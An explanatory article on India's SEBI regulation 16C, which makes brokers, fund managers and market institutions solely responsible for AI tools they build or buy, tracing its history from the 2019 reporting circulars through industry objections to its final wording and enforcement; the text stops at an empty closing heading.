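# India's rule making securities firms responsible for the AI tools they use: SEBI regulation 16C

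## From reporting AI tools to answering for them, 2019 to November 2024

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the country's securities markets, wrote regulation 16C to govern the use of artificial intelligence by brokers, fund managers and similar firms. The regulation, in force since 10 February 2025, makes each firm "solely responsible" for the investor data its AI tools handle, for the output it relies on and for its compliance with the law, whether it built the tools or bought them from a technology company. SEBI's earlier rules on AI, from 2019, required firms only to report the tools they used.

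### SEBI and the firms it regulates

A 1992 statute makes SEBI responsible for protecting investors and for developing and regulating the securities market. SEBI makes binding regulations and also issues circulars, which are shorter directions to particular groups of firms. The regulations call SEBI itself "the Board", which can be confusing because SEBI also has a governing board that approves new regulations.

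Many of the firms SEBI oversees are intermediaries, which stand between investors and the market. A stock broker carries out a client's orders. A depository participant, often a bank or a broker, runs the account in which a client holds shares electronically. An asset management company invests the pooled money of a mutual fund. Separate regulations govern each kind of business, and the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008* (the Intermediaries Regulations) add a common set of rules. These cover registration, conduct, compliance officers and investors' complaints, and their general obligations take effect for each class of firm on a date that SEBI notifies. SEBI can suspend or cancel the certificate that a firm needs to operate.

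In August 2024 SEBI added a definition of "person regulated by the Board" to the Intermediaries Regulations. It covers anyone registered with SEBI under section 12 of the 1992 Act, the asset management companies of mutual funds, the managers of real estate investment trusts, and the investment managers of alternative investment funds and infrastructure investment trusts. SEBI wrote the definition for a ban on dealings with people who give investment advice without its permission, and used it again in its AI proposal less than three months later. "Regulated firm" below means anyone this definition covers.

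Stock exchanges, clearing corporations (which settle the trades made on an exchange) and depositories (which hold securities electronically) form a separate group that SEBI calls market infrastructure institutions. Its investor page, *Market Infrastructure Institutions (MIIs)*, describes them as the backbone of a well-regulated market. Two sets of regulations from 2018 govern them, one for exchanges and clearing corporations and one for depositories. Applying an AI rule to the whole market therefore meant amending three sets of regulations, so SEBI's 2024 proposal had three parallel parts.

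### The inventory of 2019

SEBI began with a survey of brokers and depository participants, set out in a circular of 4 January 2019, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019). Firms were selling more products with AI in them, such as "robo advisors" that generate investment advice automatically, and SEBI wanted an inventory so that it would understand the market before it had to make policy. It also observed that most AI systems "are black boxes" whose behaviour is hard to quantify, so firms had to take care that the financial benefits they advertised did not amount to misrepresentation. Judging by this text, SEBI's worry in 2019 was that firms would oversell their AI, and the circular did not address who should be liable when a tool went wrong.

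Brokers filed their returns with their stock exchange, and depository participants with their depository, within 15 days of the end of each quarter, beginning with the quarter ending March 2019. The exchanges and depositories had to compile the returns and send the result to SEBI within 30 days of the end of the quarter. SEBI's second circular of the same title (2019), dated 31 January, required market infrastructure institutions to report their own systems directly to SEBI, also within 15 days of the end of each quarter. SEBI's third circular in the series (2019), dated 9 May, extended the reporting to mutual funds from the June quarter. They sent their returns to the Association of Mutual Funds in India, the industry's trade body, which had to keep them confidential and send SEBI a consolidated version.

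The scope differed from group to group. For brokers, SEBI counted systems offered to investors for investing and trading, systems that spread investment strategies or advice, and systems for compliance work. In all of these, the AI had to be "portrayed as a part of the public product offering" or used for compliance or management. Read literally, this condition excludes a customer-facing system whose AI the firm never advertised. It suits a circular about advertising but makes an inventory incomplete. SEBI kept most of the phrase in its 2024 draft. For mutual funds, SEBI kept the condition but added systems used internally "for any other purpose". For market infrastructure institutions, it asked only about compliance and management uses.

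On what counts as AI, SEBI used one list in all three circulars, and the list is very wide. It covers:

- software that processes language, such as chatbots;
- neural networks;
- machine learning in general, with decision trees and random forests among the examples;
- systems that use statistical heuristics, or that sort data without categories fixed in advance;
- systems that adjust their own parameters through feedback;
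- systems that maintain a knowledge base.

SEBI also left the list open by writing "but not limited to". A decision tree, a statistical method that long predates the current interest in AI, counted just as a deep neural network did, so a firm could truthfully report fairly ordinary statistics as an "AI system". The breadth also had an advantage, because SEBI did not need to rewrite the list when generative AI arrived a few years later.

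A broker gave each system's name, start date and area of use, and stated whether the system initiated or executed orders, managed portfolios or gave advice. Other fields covered the claims the firm had made about the AI and its safeguards against "abnormal behavior". The broker also stated whether it had built the system internally, through a solution provider or jointly with one, a question that anticipated the later rule. No field covered errors, losses, complaints or the number of clients affected.

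SEBI routinely received less than this. For the exchanges' and depositories' consolidated reports, it prescribed a table with columns for the firm, the system, its starting date and its area of use, plus some entries on system audits and inspections. The table had no column for safeguards, advertised claims or who had built the tool. The exchanges had that information, and SEBI could presumably have asked for it, but the regular report on brokers was closer to a register than to an assessment. Only the audit and inspection entries went further, since they would show whether an auditor had made adverse comments or an inspector had found irregularities. Finsec Law Advisors' *Monitoring the use of AI and ML technologies by market participants*, a law firm's note on the January circular, treats the regime as both a check on these technologies and a way of collecting information about them, though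 judging by the design of the consolidated form, collecting information came first.

SEBI originally required returns only from brokers that used AI. By mid-2023 every active member of the National Stock Exchange of India had to file, and a broker without AI had to submit a nil return. The exchange's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2023) defines an active member as one with at least one trade in the quarter, and sets a penalty of 10,000 rupees (about 120 US dollars) for each missed return. SEBI then made the returns less frequent. In a December 2023 circular, *Change in submission timeline for reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the exchange told brokers using algorithm software to report every half-year and the rest to report once a year.

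For brokers using algorithm software, the last round of returns before the 2024 proposal covered April to September 2024. In an October 2024 circular, the National Stock Exchange of India set the deadline at 15 October, four weeks before SEBI published the proposal. Regulation 16C did not replace the returns. The exchange called for them again in an April 2026 circular, for periods ending in March 2026.

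### What the returns showed

SEBI described the results in a memorandum that asked its governing board, in December 2024, to approve the new rule. SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools* contains a short table of uses, drawn from the returns:

| Who reported | What they used AI for |
|---|---|
| Stock brokers and depository participants | Surveillance, order execution, identity checks on clients, anti-money-laundering |
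| Market infrastructure institutions | Surveillance, risk management, data analysis, behaviour analysis, generative AI for reviewing documents, orders and reports, cyber security, cyber infrastructure, chatbots |
| Mutual funds | Surveillance, customer service by email, WhatsApp and chatbot, cyber security, customer segmentation |

Surveillance is the only use common to all three groups. Investors never see many of the other uses. SEBI distinguished core operations, such as risk management and identity checks, from operations "involving investor interface", including order execution, customer segmentation and customer service. The distinction matters for a rule meant to protect investors because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer, or a program that mishandles an order, can hurt a client directly, whereas a fault in a cyber security tool reaches the client through a breach.

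The table does not show how many brokers used AI, how many clients dealt with it or how much trading passed through it. It also records no incidents of harm, but the forms had no field for them. SEBI called the list "indicative", so it may omit some uses. The lack of counts is harder to explain, because active brokers on the National Stock Exchange had to file even when they had nothing to report. Their returns should have allowed SEBI to work out what share of them used AI and how that share had changed.

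The table shows that by 2024 AI was in use in all three parts of the market, in some cases to deal with investors. SEBI concluded from it that AI tools play "an increasingly important role" in both kinds of operation, but a list made at one date cannot show an increase.

A later list of AI uses suggests that the December 2024 table was incomplete. SEBI's *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*, a draft released for consultation in June 2025, drew on presentations that exchanges, brokers and mutual funds had made to a working group. The brokers' uses it lists include product recommendation and "product propensity", which normally means estimating which clients are likely to buy which products. Neither appears in the December 2024 table. Brokers may have adopted these uses since then, but it seems likelier that the table left them out. The two lists alone cannot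 settle the question. Either way, the summary on which the board approved the rule omitted the brokers' uses most closely tied to selling.

### The case for a duty

On 13 November 2024 SEBI published its proposal in a consultation paper, *Proposed amendments with respect to assigning responsibility* (2024). SEBI argued in only a few paragraphs that AI benefits the market, but that investors need protection as its use spreads, and that the existing rules only make firms report their tools. It therefore saw "a pressing need to assign responsibility" to the firms that use AI, so that they would deploy it with "more seriousness".

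SEBI listed the benefits AI may bring: efficiency, accurate decisions, risk management, timely reporting and easier transactions for investors. It gave no figures, but the case for making firms answer for AI would be no weaker if AI turned out to be less useful than SEBI supposed. The list mainly helps to explain why SEBI proposed a duty on users and no limits on use.

The spread of AI matters more, because it is what makes the need "pressing". Again, SEBI gave no evidence for it. It wrote that the use of AI was "on the rise" and might play a growing part in market analysis, stock selection, investment strategies and portfolio construction. It cited the 2019 circulars as background but none of their results, after more than five years of returns. The table that appeared a month later included none of those four uses. The nearest entry was order execution, which is different from choosing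 stocks. SEBI therefore based its public argument on AI that picks investments, while the evidence it gave its board was mostly about AI that watches, checks and answers messages. Both kinds may well have been growing, and SEBI was probably right, but it did not use the means it had to demonstrate the growth.

The claim that reporting assigns no responsibility has the best support, because the circulars require firms to fill in a form but contain nothing on who is responsible for a wrong output. A legal commentary published by Chambers described the proposal as a move beyond reporting, towards making firms responsible and liable.

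The law as a whole may not have had a gap. The Intermediaries Regulations already required an intermediary to have reasonable grounds to believe a security suitable before recommending it to a client likely to rely on the advice, with no exception for advice produced by a program. To show a gap, SEBI would have needed an example, such as a broker that escaped a penalty by blaming its software or an investor whose complaint failed because nobody could establish whose fault the error was. Its 2024 consultation paper has no such example. The paper also leaves out SEBI's best argument, which rests on its own 2019 remark about black boxes. If nobody can see why a tool produced a given output, it may be impossible to trace the fault afterwards, so it helps to name the responsible party beforehand.

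SEBI also predicted that a duty would make firms more serious. As with other kinds of liability, a firm that knows it will be held responsible has a reason to test a tool before using it, and to turn down a tool it cannot test. That reason is stronger if the firm thinks SEBI is likely to act. SEBI offered no evidence that firms had been careless, although brokers, funds and exchanges had been describing their safeguards on the reporting forms since 2019, and repeated thin or empty answers would have been evidence of carelessness. In the memorandum to its board, SEBI repeated the prediction in nearly the same words, as something the duty "is expected to" achieve.

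The consultation paper's final recommendation went further than its argument. SEBI wanted the duty to apply whatever the scope and size of a firm's AI use, so a small broker with a chatbot would have the same duty as a large one with automated order execution. It gave no reason for treating them alike. SEBI also wanted the firm to be "solely" responsible. The steps above, if accepted, show that a firm should be responsible for the AI it uses. They don't show that it should be solely responsible, because they never mention third-party providers, the outside companies that supply the tools. Providers appear only in the draft regulations, which cover bought and in-house tools in the same terms. *Mkt regulator Sebi mulls action for lapses in Artificial intelligence usage* (Tiwari, 2024), a news report from the day the paper was published, pointed out that a firm alone would answer for investors'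 privacy and the tool's output even when the technology came from someone else.

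## The industry's objections and the final wording, November 2024 to February 2025

SEBI took public comments on its proposal from 13 to 28 November 2024. SEBI (2024) announced on 18 December that its governing board had approved the rule, along with 18 other items. The notification amending the Intermediaries Regulations is dated 6 February 2025, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *SEBI Introduces Provisions in Relation to Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Regulation 16C took effect on 10 February, when the official gazette published it. The parallel rule for stock exchanges and clearing corporations took effect the same day, and the one for depositories on 1 April, according to Fox Mandal's *Regulated Entities Responsible for Output of AI Usage*.

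### ASIFMA's case

The best-documented objection came from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with more than 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. On 6 December 2024 Tiwari, in *FPI lobby opposes Sebi's proposed norms for regulating AI and ML*, quoted several passages from its submission to SEBI. ("FPI" stands for foreign portfolio investors, the overseas institutions that buy Indian securities.)

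ASIFMA accepted that financial institutions "will remain accountable", but its main argument was that responsibility and liability for each part of an AI system's life cycle should lie with whoever controls that part. It added that for generative AI, the division would depend on how the firm deploys the model. Suppose a broker builds a chatbot for clients on a language model rented from a technology company. The company runs the servers, and the broker writes the chatbot's instructions. Under ASIFMA's scheme, the company would be liable if the servers leaked clients' messages, and the broker would be liable if its instructions led the chatbot to recommend unsuitable shares. Under SEBI's draft, the broker is responsible in both cases.

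ASIFMA's scheme is attractive because liability can make a party more careful only about things it can change. A broker cannot retrain a rented model, and a small broker has little power to bargain with a large technology company. Making the broker liable for defects inside the model therefore makes it, to some extent, the provider's insurer. But the client usually has no contract with the provider and no way to find out which part of the system failed. The broker and the provider could blame each other for a long time, especially over a model that neither can fully explain. The broker also decides whether to use the tool at all, and ASIFMA's scheme seems to give that control too little weight.

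In an October 2025 letter to Malaysia's central bank arguing against new regulation, ASIFMA (2025) wrote that financial firms are "best placed to mitigate the risks associated with high-risk AI applications". This also supports SEBI's side, because if firms are best placed to reduce the risks, there is good reason to hold them responsible when they fail to.

It is hard to tell how far apart ASIFMA and SEBI were, because "accountable" can mean more than one thing. If it means that SEBI may penalise the firm for any fault in the tool, ASIFMA had conceded most of what SEBI wanted. The remaining dispute would be over who finally bears the cost, which a firm and its provider can settle by contract. Chambers' *SEBI's Framework on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools* advised firms to make "back-to-back arrangements" with their providers. But ASIFMA wrote of "responsibility (and liability)", which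 suggests that it also wanted firms to have a defence against SEBI when the fault lay outside their control. With such a defence in place, SEBI would have needed a way to act against providers, and the definition of a regulated firm does not cover a company merely because it supplies AI tools.

ASIFMA also objected that SEBI's single duty for every use of AI could lead to over-regulation. In the Malaysian letter, ASIFMA argued that regulators should rely on existing rules where they can, and should limit any "absolutely necessary" oversight of AI to tools that clients deal with. That would be a large exemption, because ASIFMA says in the same letter that financial firms have so far used AI mainly for internal work such as identity checks, fraud detection and risk management.

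SEBI's draft did not require every firm to test and document every tool in a set way, which weakens the complaint. A firm's liability also depends to some degree on how much harm its tools can do. The burden comes more from uncertainty. A firm needs to know roughly what it might be liable for before it can decide how much to spend on checking its tools, and the draft left that unclear.

Part of the uncertainty was about what counts as AI. ASIFMA asked SEBI to adopt the definition written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under it, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In its letter to Malaysia, ASIFMA argued that firms operating in several countries could then work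 with one definition, and that a clear definition would exclude technology that isn't AI. SEBI's draft provided that AI tools "may include any application or software programme or executable system", without specifying what separates an AI tool from any other program. The OECD's test of inference would have filled that gap, but it might not have narrowed the rule much, because even a decision tree trained on past data infers its predictions from its input and would still count.

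### The comments SEBI withheld

SEBI's December memorandum to its board had two annexes on the consultation. One was a table of all the responses by proposal, and the other was a summary and detailed analysis of them. SEBI removed both annexes and one paragraph from the published version, noting each time that it had "excised" the material "for reasons of confidentiality".

The public record of industry opinion is therefore partial. It does not show how many people responded, or whether Indian brokers and mutual funds shared ASIFMA's view. Small brokers might have worried less about international consistency and more about the terms for buying software. Third-party providers had an interest in keeping the word "solely", because it excludes them from responsibility, and investors' groups may have favoured it too. The law firms' notes on the draft show where lawyers found it unclear, but they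 were written for clients and are little evidence of what the industry as a whole wanted.

SEBI normally withheld comments. IndiaCorpLaw's *SEBI's New Consultation Procedure for Making Regulations* (2025) observes that SEBI had "rarely, if ever" published a paper explaining how it dealt with the comments it received. At the same December meeting, SEBI's board approved regulations on how SEBI makes regulations, and SEBI notified them on 13 February 2025, three days after regulation 16C took effect. The new regulations commit SEBI to allowing at least 21 days for comments in ordinary cases and to publishing its reasons for rejecting any (SEBI, 2025). If they had applied a few months earlier, SEBI would have had to explain why it rejected shared liability and the OECD definition.

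### What SEBI changed

SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025), notified in February, follows the November draft closely, but two of the changes affect its meaning.

| Point | Draft, November 2024 | Final text, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI tools or technologies "specified by the Board" as AI and machine learning techniques | AI and machine learning tools and techniques, with no mention of SEBI specifying them |
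| Output | The firm is responsible "if the output" of the tools "is relied upon or dealt with" | The firm is responsible "for the output" of the tools "it relies upon or deals with" |
| Share of responsibility | "solely responsible" | Unchanged |
| Scale of use | Irrelevant | Unchanged |
| Tools bought from others | Covered | Unchanged |
| Definition of AI | Open-ended; the tools "may include any application" | Almost unchanged; no OECD definition |

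The final text dropped the draft's reference to techniques "specified by the Board", which could have tied the rule to a list. SEBI already had one in its 2019 circulars. Firms could have checked their software against a list, and SEBI could have added to it as the technology changed. Firms can no longer argue that SEBI never specified their kind of software, but the final text also gives them less guidance than the draft did, although ASIFMA had asked for a clearer boundary around AI.

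The final version clarified the clause on output. The draft made a firm solely responsible "if" someone relied on the output, without specifying what the firm was responsible for or who had to rely on the output. On its face, the final wording makes the firm responsible for the output and identifies the firm ("it") as the one that relies on the output or deals with it.

SEBI had settled on these words by 18 December, within three weeks of the deadline for comments. Informist's *SEBI OKs amending rules on use of 3rd party AI tools* (2024), a news report from that evening, repeats them from SEBI's press release. They also appear in the memorandum to the board, which does not mention or explain the change. It summarises the November draft as though the draft had contained the new wording.

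ASIFMA's submission became public during those three weeks, and SEBI altered the clause it had complained about. The evidence doesn't establish that the complaint caused the change. Other respondents may have made the same point, and a purely grammatical correction could have produced much the same sentence. The memorandum fits a grammatical correction slightly better, since it treats the old and new wording as equivalent. Any reasons SEBI had may be in the parts of the memorandum it removed.

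### Who answers for a client's decision

In its sharpest objection, reported by Tiwari, ASIFMA told SEBI that a firm should not be responsible for "any bad decisions by a client" when the tool's output was "otherwise accurate and fair". For example, a broker's app might use AI to summarise company accounts and correctly tell a client that a company has heavy debts. If the client bought the shares anyway and lost money, the broker seemed to be responsible under the draft, because the client had relied on the output, or at least dealt with it.

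Under the narrower reading of the final text, this problem does not arise, because the clause does not cover a summary that the client relied on and the broker did not. This reading is natural if "it relies upon" is taken alone. It is harder to reconcile with "or deals with", because a broker that generates a summary and sends it to a client has arguably dealt with it.

The narrower reading would also excuse brokers in the sort of case for which SEBI wanted a rule. Suppose the app's summary had wrongly shown that the company had no debts. Again, only the client would have relied on it, so the broker would escape the clause. This reading is hard to reconcile with SEBI's definition, which expressly includes tools that a firm offers to investors, because the output clause would rarely cover what investors receive from those tools. The grammar does not settle the question, because "it relies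 upon or deals with" may describe either the output or the "tools and techniques" just before it. If it describes the tools and techniques, a firm that relies on a tool is responsible for everything the tool produces.

A more plausible way to meet ASIFMA's objection is to separate the output from the client's decision. The final text makes the firm responsible "for the output", so the firm answers for the false summary but not for the loss that followed the correct one, which came from the client's own judgment. ASIFMA's own wording allows for this distinction, since it asked for protection only where the output was accurate and fair.

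SEBI's drafting history gives this reading some support. In the body of its 2024 consultation paper, SEBI recommended making firms solely responsible for "all the consequences" of using AI, but it left those words out of both the draft and final regulations. While the proposal was still open, Conventus Law's *SEBI's Proposed New Amendments On Usage Of AI Tools By Regulated Entities* interpreted the draft as making firms liable to investors for all consequences of outputs that anyone relied on "for any purpose". That interpretation is harder to defend for the final text, although a court could still decide that responsibility for an output includes responsibility for the resulting losses.

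The distinction between output and decision, even if it is right, does not work equally well for every tool. Chambers pointed out that many AI systems produce only probabilities, such as risk scores, and leave the decision to the user. If a tool puts a bond's chance of default at 5 per cent and the bond defaults, the tool may still have been accurate. Checking would mean finding out whether about one in twenty of all the bonds it rated at 5 per cent defaulted. The firm may have those records, but the client almost certainly does not. Chambers also asked whether SEBI meant to make firms responsible for matters they would normally cover with a risk warning, and what should happen when outside data or models shaped the output. The final text makes firms responsible for tools they buy but contains nothing specific on outside data or warnings.

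The law firm Bharucha & Partners takes the contrary view of the final rule. It says an intermediary cannot disclaim responsibility merely because a client independently chose to act "without relying on the outputs" of the intermediary's AI tool. Taken literally, this is very hard to find in regulation 16C, which mentions neither disclaimers nor clients' independent choices. It would also be odd for a firm to be responsible for advice that the client ignored. Bharucha & Partners then describes ASIFMA's objection as a response to this approach, so it may have meant something weaker, that a firm is not released just because the client made the final choice. The regulation's words "deals with" give some support to this weaker claim. The claim is also compatible with the distinction between output and decision, provided that the firm is responsible only when the output was at fault. The regulation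 does not state that condition, and a cautious firm would probably not rely on it until SEBI or a court has confirmed it.

### The comparison with other countries

In the passage Tiwari quotes, ASIFMA warned that India would be "an outlier" among regulators if SEBI really intended to hold firms responsible for a client's bad decision based on accurate AI output. Confirming this would require knowing how other regulators treat such decisions, but the available comparisons mostly concern other things.

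The widest survey is a March 2025 report on AI in capital markets by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of securities regulators. According to Bharucha & Partners, IOSCO found that some regulators supervise an activity in the same way whatever technology a firm uses, while others are writing rules specifically for AI. India was therefore not unusual in having an AI rule. Holding the firm responsible does not seem unusual either, because under technology-neutral rules a firm presumably answers for bad advice whether a person or a program produced it.

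SEBI's rule looks more unusual in its scope. In its letter to Malaysia's central bank, ASIFMA listed three texts from elsewhere in Asia that deal only with AI in services to customers: the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's circular on consumer protection and generative AI; Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency; and a South Korean guideline on AI in financial services. Regulation 16C also covers tools firms use internally. Its legal form differs too, since SEBI can punish a breach, whereas Singapore issued principles and South Korea a guideline. ASIFMA chose these examples to persuade Malaysia to keep its own rules narrow, so they are not a neutral sample. As ASIFMA describes them, they also don't cover clients who make bad decisions based on accurate output, which was the subject of its warning to SEBI.

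The European Union's AI Act contrasts more clearly with the word "solely". In its letter, ASIFMA commends the Act for distinguishing between the responsibilities of those who provide an AI system, those who deploy it and those who use it, which is close to the shared responsibility ASIFMA had wanted from SEBI. The comparison is slightly unfair to SEBI, because the AI Act is a general law that applies directly to technology companies, while SEBI was amending rules for securities firms.

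Singapore may not remain an example of the narrow approach. By early 2026 its financial regulator was consulting on guidelines for managing AI risk. ASIFMA (2026) responded with a complaint similar to its earlier one in India, urging the regulator to base its oversight on "context, use, and impact".

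## What regulation 16C requires and how SEBI can enforce it

The first part of regulation 16C makes a regulated firm that uses AI tools "solely responsible" for three things. The second part lets SEBI act on violations, and an explanation at the end defines the terms. SEBI's consolidated text of April 2026 shows no change to the regulation since February 2025.

### Firms and tools within the rule

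Brokers and others registered under section 12 of the SEBI Act hold a certificate in their own name. For mutual funds and the other funds and trusts in the definition of a regulated firm, the certificate normally belongs to the fund or trust, not to its managing company, so SEBI named that company separately. Naming the manager makes sense because the manager chooses the software, but it complicates enforcement.

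The rule applies to AI tools a firm uses "for conducting its business and servicing its investors". SEBI very likely meant to cover tools used for either purpose, though a literal reading of "and" would exclude a surveillance program that no investor deals with. SEBI's explanation expressly covers tools a firm uses internally, and its December 2024 memorandum to its board used "or" between the same two kinds of use.

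The definition of an AI tool is open-ended, but it sets two conditions. The firm must offer the tool to investors or other stakeholders, or use it internally for trading, advice or its other activities. The tool must also be "portrayed as part of the products offered to the public" or used for "compliance or management or other business purposes". A similar condition in 2019 could exclude a chatbot whose AI the broker never advertised. The current definition covers such a chatbot because it includes "other business purposes", which apply to nearly everything a firm runs.

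On this reading, the description also covers a payroll spreadsheet. Only the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence and machine learning" excludes it, and the list in the 2019 circulars is still a rough guide to that meaning. A firm that has reported a program to its exchange as AI would find it hard to argue later that it is not AI.

The duties apply "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption", so a firm is responsible even for trial runs or a tool that only one employee uses. The wording doesn't specify how much checking SEBI will expect, which could still vary with the risk. SEBI may, however, exempt a firm from any provision of the Intermediaries Regulations for up to twelve months while the firm tests a product on a limited set of customers, in what the regulations call a "regulatory sandbox".

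### The three duties

The first duty covers "the privacy, security and integrity" of investors' and stakeholders' data. SEBI doesn't define these terms. Integrity presumably means, as it usually does in data security, that records stay complete and unaltered, so the duty would extend to a tool that corrupts a client's records without revealing them. The code of conduct in the same regulations already says an intermediary must not "divulge" clients' confidential information without permission. A firm whose supplier was hacked could answer that it had divulged nothing, but that defence fails under regulation 16C because the firm is responsible for the data's security "throughout the processes involved", which most naturally includes processing on a supplier's computers. Devendra Bankar, in *AI does not absolve data privacy responsibility*, a law firm's note on the proposal, also treats a firm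 as equally responsible for tools it builds and tools it buys.

Regulation 16C is less clear about whether the duty covers only data that the AI tool handles. Read alone, the clause could make a broker that uses a chatbot "solely responsible" under the regulation for a theft from its paper archive. The reference to "the processes involved" suggests that the duty is limited to data the tool handles.

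The second duty covers the output that a firm "relies upon or deals with". This wording is easiest to apply to internal tools, because a firm that acts on a risk score has clearly relied on it. For output that reaches clients, the most plausible reading is that the firm is responsible for incorrect output but not for the client's own decision. SEBI did not set an accuracy standard or require testing before use.

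The third duty is "compliance with applicable laws in force". In the gazetted text, this clause begins with "for". SEBI's consolidated copy mistakenly omits the "f", which makes the clause read as an alternative to the other two duties.

The third duty may go further than the existing condition of a firm's certificate that it obey the securities laws. The Intermediaries Regulations define "securities laws" as three particular Acts and the rules and regulations made under them, but for this duty SEBI used the wider phrase "applicable laws". A firm whose AI tool broke the Information Technology Act, 2000, which Bharucha & Partners call the principal law on electronic transactions, might therefore also breach regulation 16C. A narrower interpretation is that the clause only stops a firm from blaming its software or supplier when it breaks a law. SEBI probably intended something closer to this,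 since its stated aim was to assign responsibility, but the wording allows both interpretations.

### Fault, and the meaning of "solely"

Regulation 16C contains no words such as "negligently" or "reasonable care", and no defence for a careful firm. If a firm chooses a reputable supplier, tests the tool and monitors it, and the tool still fails, whether the firm has violated the rule is a matter of interpretation.

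The rest of the Intermediaries Regulations supports reading regulation 16C as imposing strict responsibility, which applies even when a firm is not at fault. Elsewhere in the regulations, SEBI wrote a standard of care when it wanted one. An intermediary needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe that a recommendation is suitable, and must exercise "due skill and diligence" over the people it employs. The code of conduct also makes an intermediary "responsible for the acts or omissions of its employees and agents", with no exception for one that supervised them well. Regulation 16C appears to extend that principle to software.

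The enforcement clause complicates this view. It lets SEBI act on a "violation" of the first part, but the first part only makes the firm responsible, without requiring it to do anything. It is hard to see how a firm could violate a statement that it is responsible for its data in the way it could violate a duty to encrypt that data. Either every bad result counts as a violation, or a firm violates the rule only when it behaves irresponsibly, for example by never checking the tool or by refusing to correct an error. On the second reading, a violation would again depend on fault.

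The strict reading fits the wording somewhat better, though a tribunal might hesitate to let SEBI cancel a blameless firm's registration. The choice of reading may matter less in practice, because SEBI can find a violation and still close the case "without any adverse action". SEBI could consider the firm's care when deciding whether to do so, even if care is no defence to the violation itself.

The word "solely" does not seem to prevent a firm from recovering its losses from the supplier, though a supplier might argue that nobody else can owe anything if the firm is solely responsible. AZB & Partners describe the new rules as assigning "liability", but the regulation uses only "responsible" and contains nothing about the contract between a firm and its supplier. SEBI was deciding who answers to it and to investors, and a supplier that promises to cover a firm's losses is bound by that promise.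 Chambers assumes that firms can rely on such promises when it advises making back-to-back arrangements.

However, a contract can shift only financial losses to the supplier, so the firm must still bear any suspension itself. A court might also object more to the firm passing on a fine, which is meant as punishment, than to it passing on compensation paid to clients. If the supplier's standard terms cap its liability at a year's fees, the firm bears any loss above that.

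### Proceedings under Chapter V

SEBI can inspect an intermediary's electronic records and internal controls before alleging any wrongdoing. The intermediary must also give inspectors reasonable access to records that someone else holds on its behalf. So if a chatbot's logs are stored on the supplier's servers, the intermediary needs a contract that lets it obtain the logs and show them to SEBI.

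For violations, regulation 16C allows SEBI to take "such action as it may deem fit", including action under Chapter V of the Intermediaries Regulations. The ordinary procedure there has five steps:

1. SEBI approves the start of proceedings, and an executive director appoints an officer, or a bench of three, who took no part in investigating or inspecting the firm.
2. The officer sends the firm a notice specifying the alleged breach, with the documents SEBI relies on. The firm has up to 21 days to reply, which the officer can extend, and in most cases it can have a hearing.
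3. The officer writes a report recommending a sanction or none, with a target of 120 days.
4. A senior official called the "competent authority" sends the firm the report and allows it up to another 21 days to respond.
5. The competent authority makes an order, again with a target of 120 days, and SEBI publishes it. The firm can appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal.

Without extensions or late hearings, the process takes about nine months from the notice. The mildest sanction is a censure. SEBI can also bar an officer or a branch, forbid the firm to take on new business for a time, or suspend or cancel its registration. After five censures on the same certificate, SEBI has to consider the heavier sanctions. A firm that loses its registration must let clients move their money and securities elsewhere at no extra cost.

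SEBI also has a faster procedure for a firm that has admitted violating the securities laws, which include SEBI's regulations. The firm then has 21 days to respond in writing, which can be extended by at most 15 days, and it gets no hearing. The competent authority aims to decide within a further 21 days and can cancel the firm's registration. A firm therefore has reason to word an apology for an AI failure carefully. Describing what went wrong is different from admitting a violation, especially while it is unclear whether regulation 16C requires fault.

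### Fund managers and fines

The ordinary Chapter V procedure covers only a person "who has been granted a certificate of registration". It may not cover a fund manager when the fund holds the certificate, even though regulation 16C mentions Chapter V as a possible response to a violation by any regulated firm. SEBI could try to proceed against the fund, but regulation 16C does not make the fund responsible, and suspending the fund would mainly hurt its investors.

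SEBI has a better route in regulation 35, which lets it give directions to intermediaries and to "other persons associated with securities market". It can order them to refund money collected from investors or to stay out of the market, or give any other direction it considers proper. It must hear them first, or soon afterwards if the matter is urgent. A fund manager is surely associated with the securities market, so the gap in Chapter V probably protects it only from sanctions on a certificate it does not have. Regulation 35 might conceivably also cover a company that supplies trading software to brokers, though applying it to one that sells access to a general language model would be harder to justify.

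The Intermediaries Regulations count mutual fund managers as intermediaries by reference to SEBI's 1996 mutual fund regulations. But SEBI replaced those regulations from 1 April 2026, according to NISM's *Regulatory Alert* (2026). A tribunal would probably read the old reference as meaning the new regulations. In any case, regulation 16C names these managers without mentioning either set of regulations.

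The Chapter V sanctions do not include fines, which come from the SEBI Act. India Code's text of the Act has separate penalty sections for mutual fund managers, alternative funds and investment trusts, advisers and analysts, and stock brokers. It is not settled whether any of these covers a failure under regulation 16C. If none does, section 15HB applies, since it covers breaches of the Act or its regulations that have no penalty of their own. Indian Kanoon's *Section 15HB in The Securities and Exchange Board of India Act, 1992* (1992) gives the range as 100,000 to 10 million rupees (one lakh to one crore, or about 1,200 to 120,000 US dollars). A large broker could easily afford the maximum, so the threat to its registration matters more.

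Parliament may replace these provisions. ANI's *Securities Market Code Bill* (2026) reported in July 2026 that a parliamentary committee had nearly finished examining a 157-clause bill that would replace the SEBI Act and two related statutes. The committee then recommended a clearer division of work between SEBI and the central bank, according to Webindia123's *Parliament panel seeks clear division of powers between SEBI and RBI* (2026). This could matter to banks that act as depository participants, since both regulators may take an interest in the same AI tool. Business Standard's *Parliament Monsoon Session ends with 12 Bills passed amid disruptions* (2026), published in August, does not include the bill in its list of key legislation.

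### Compensation for investors

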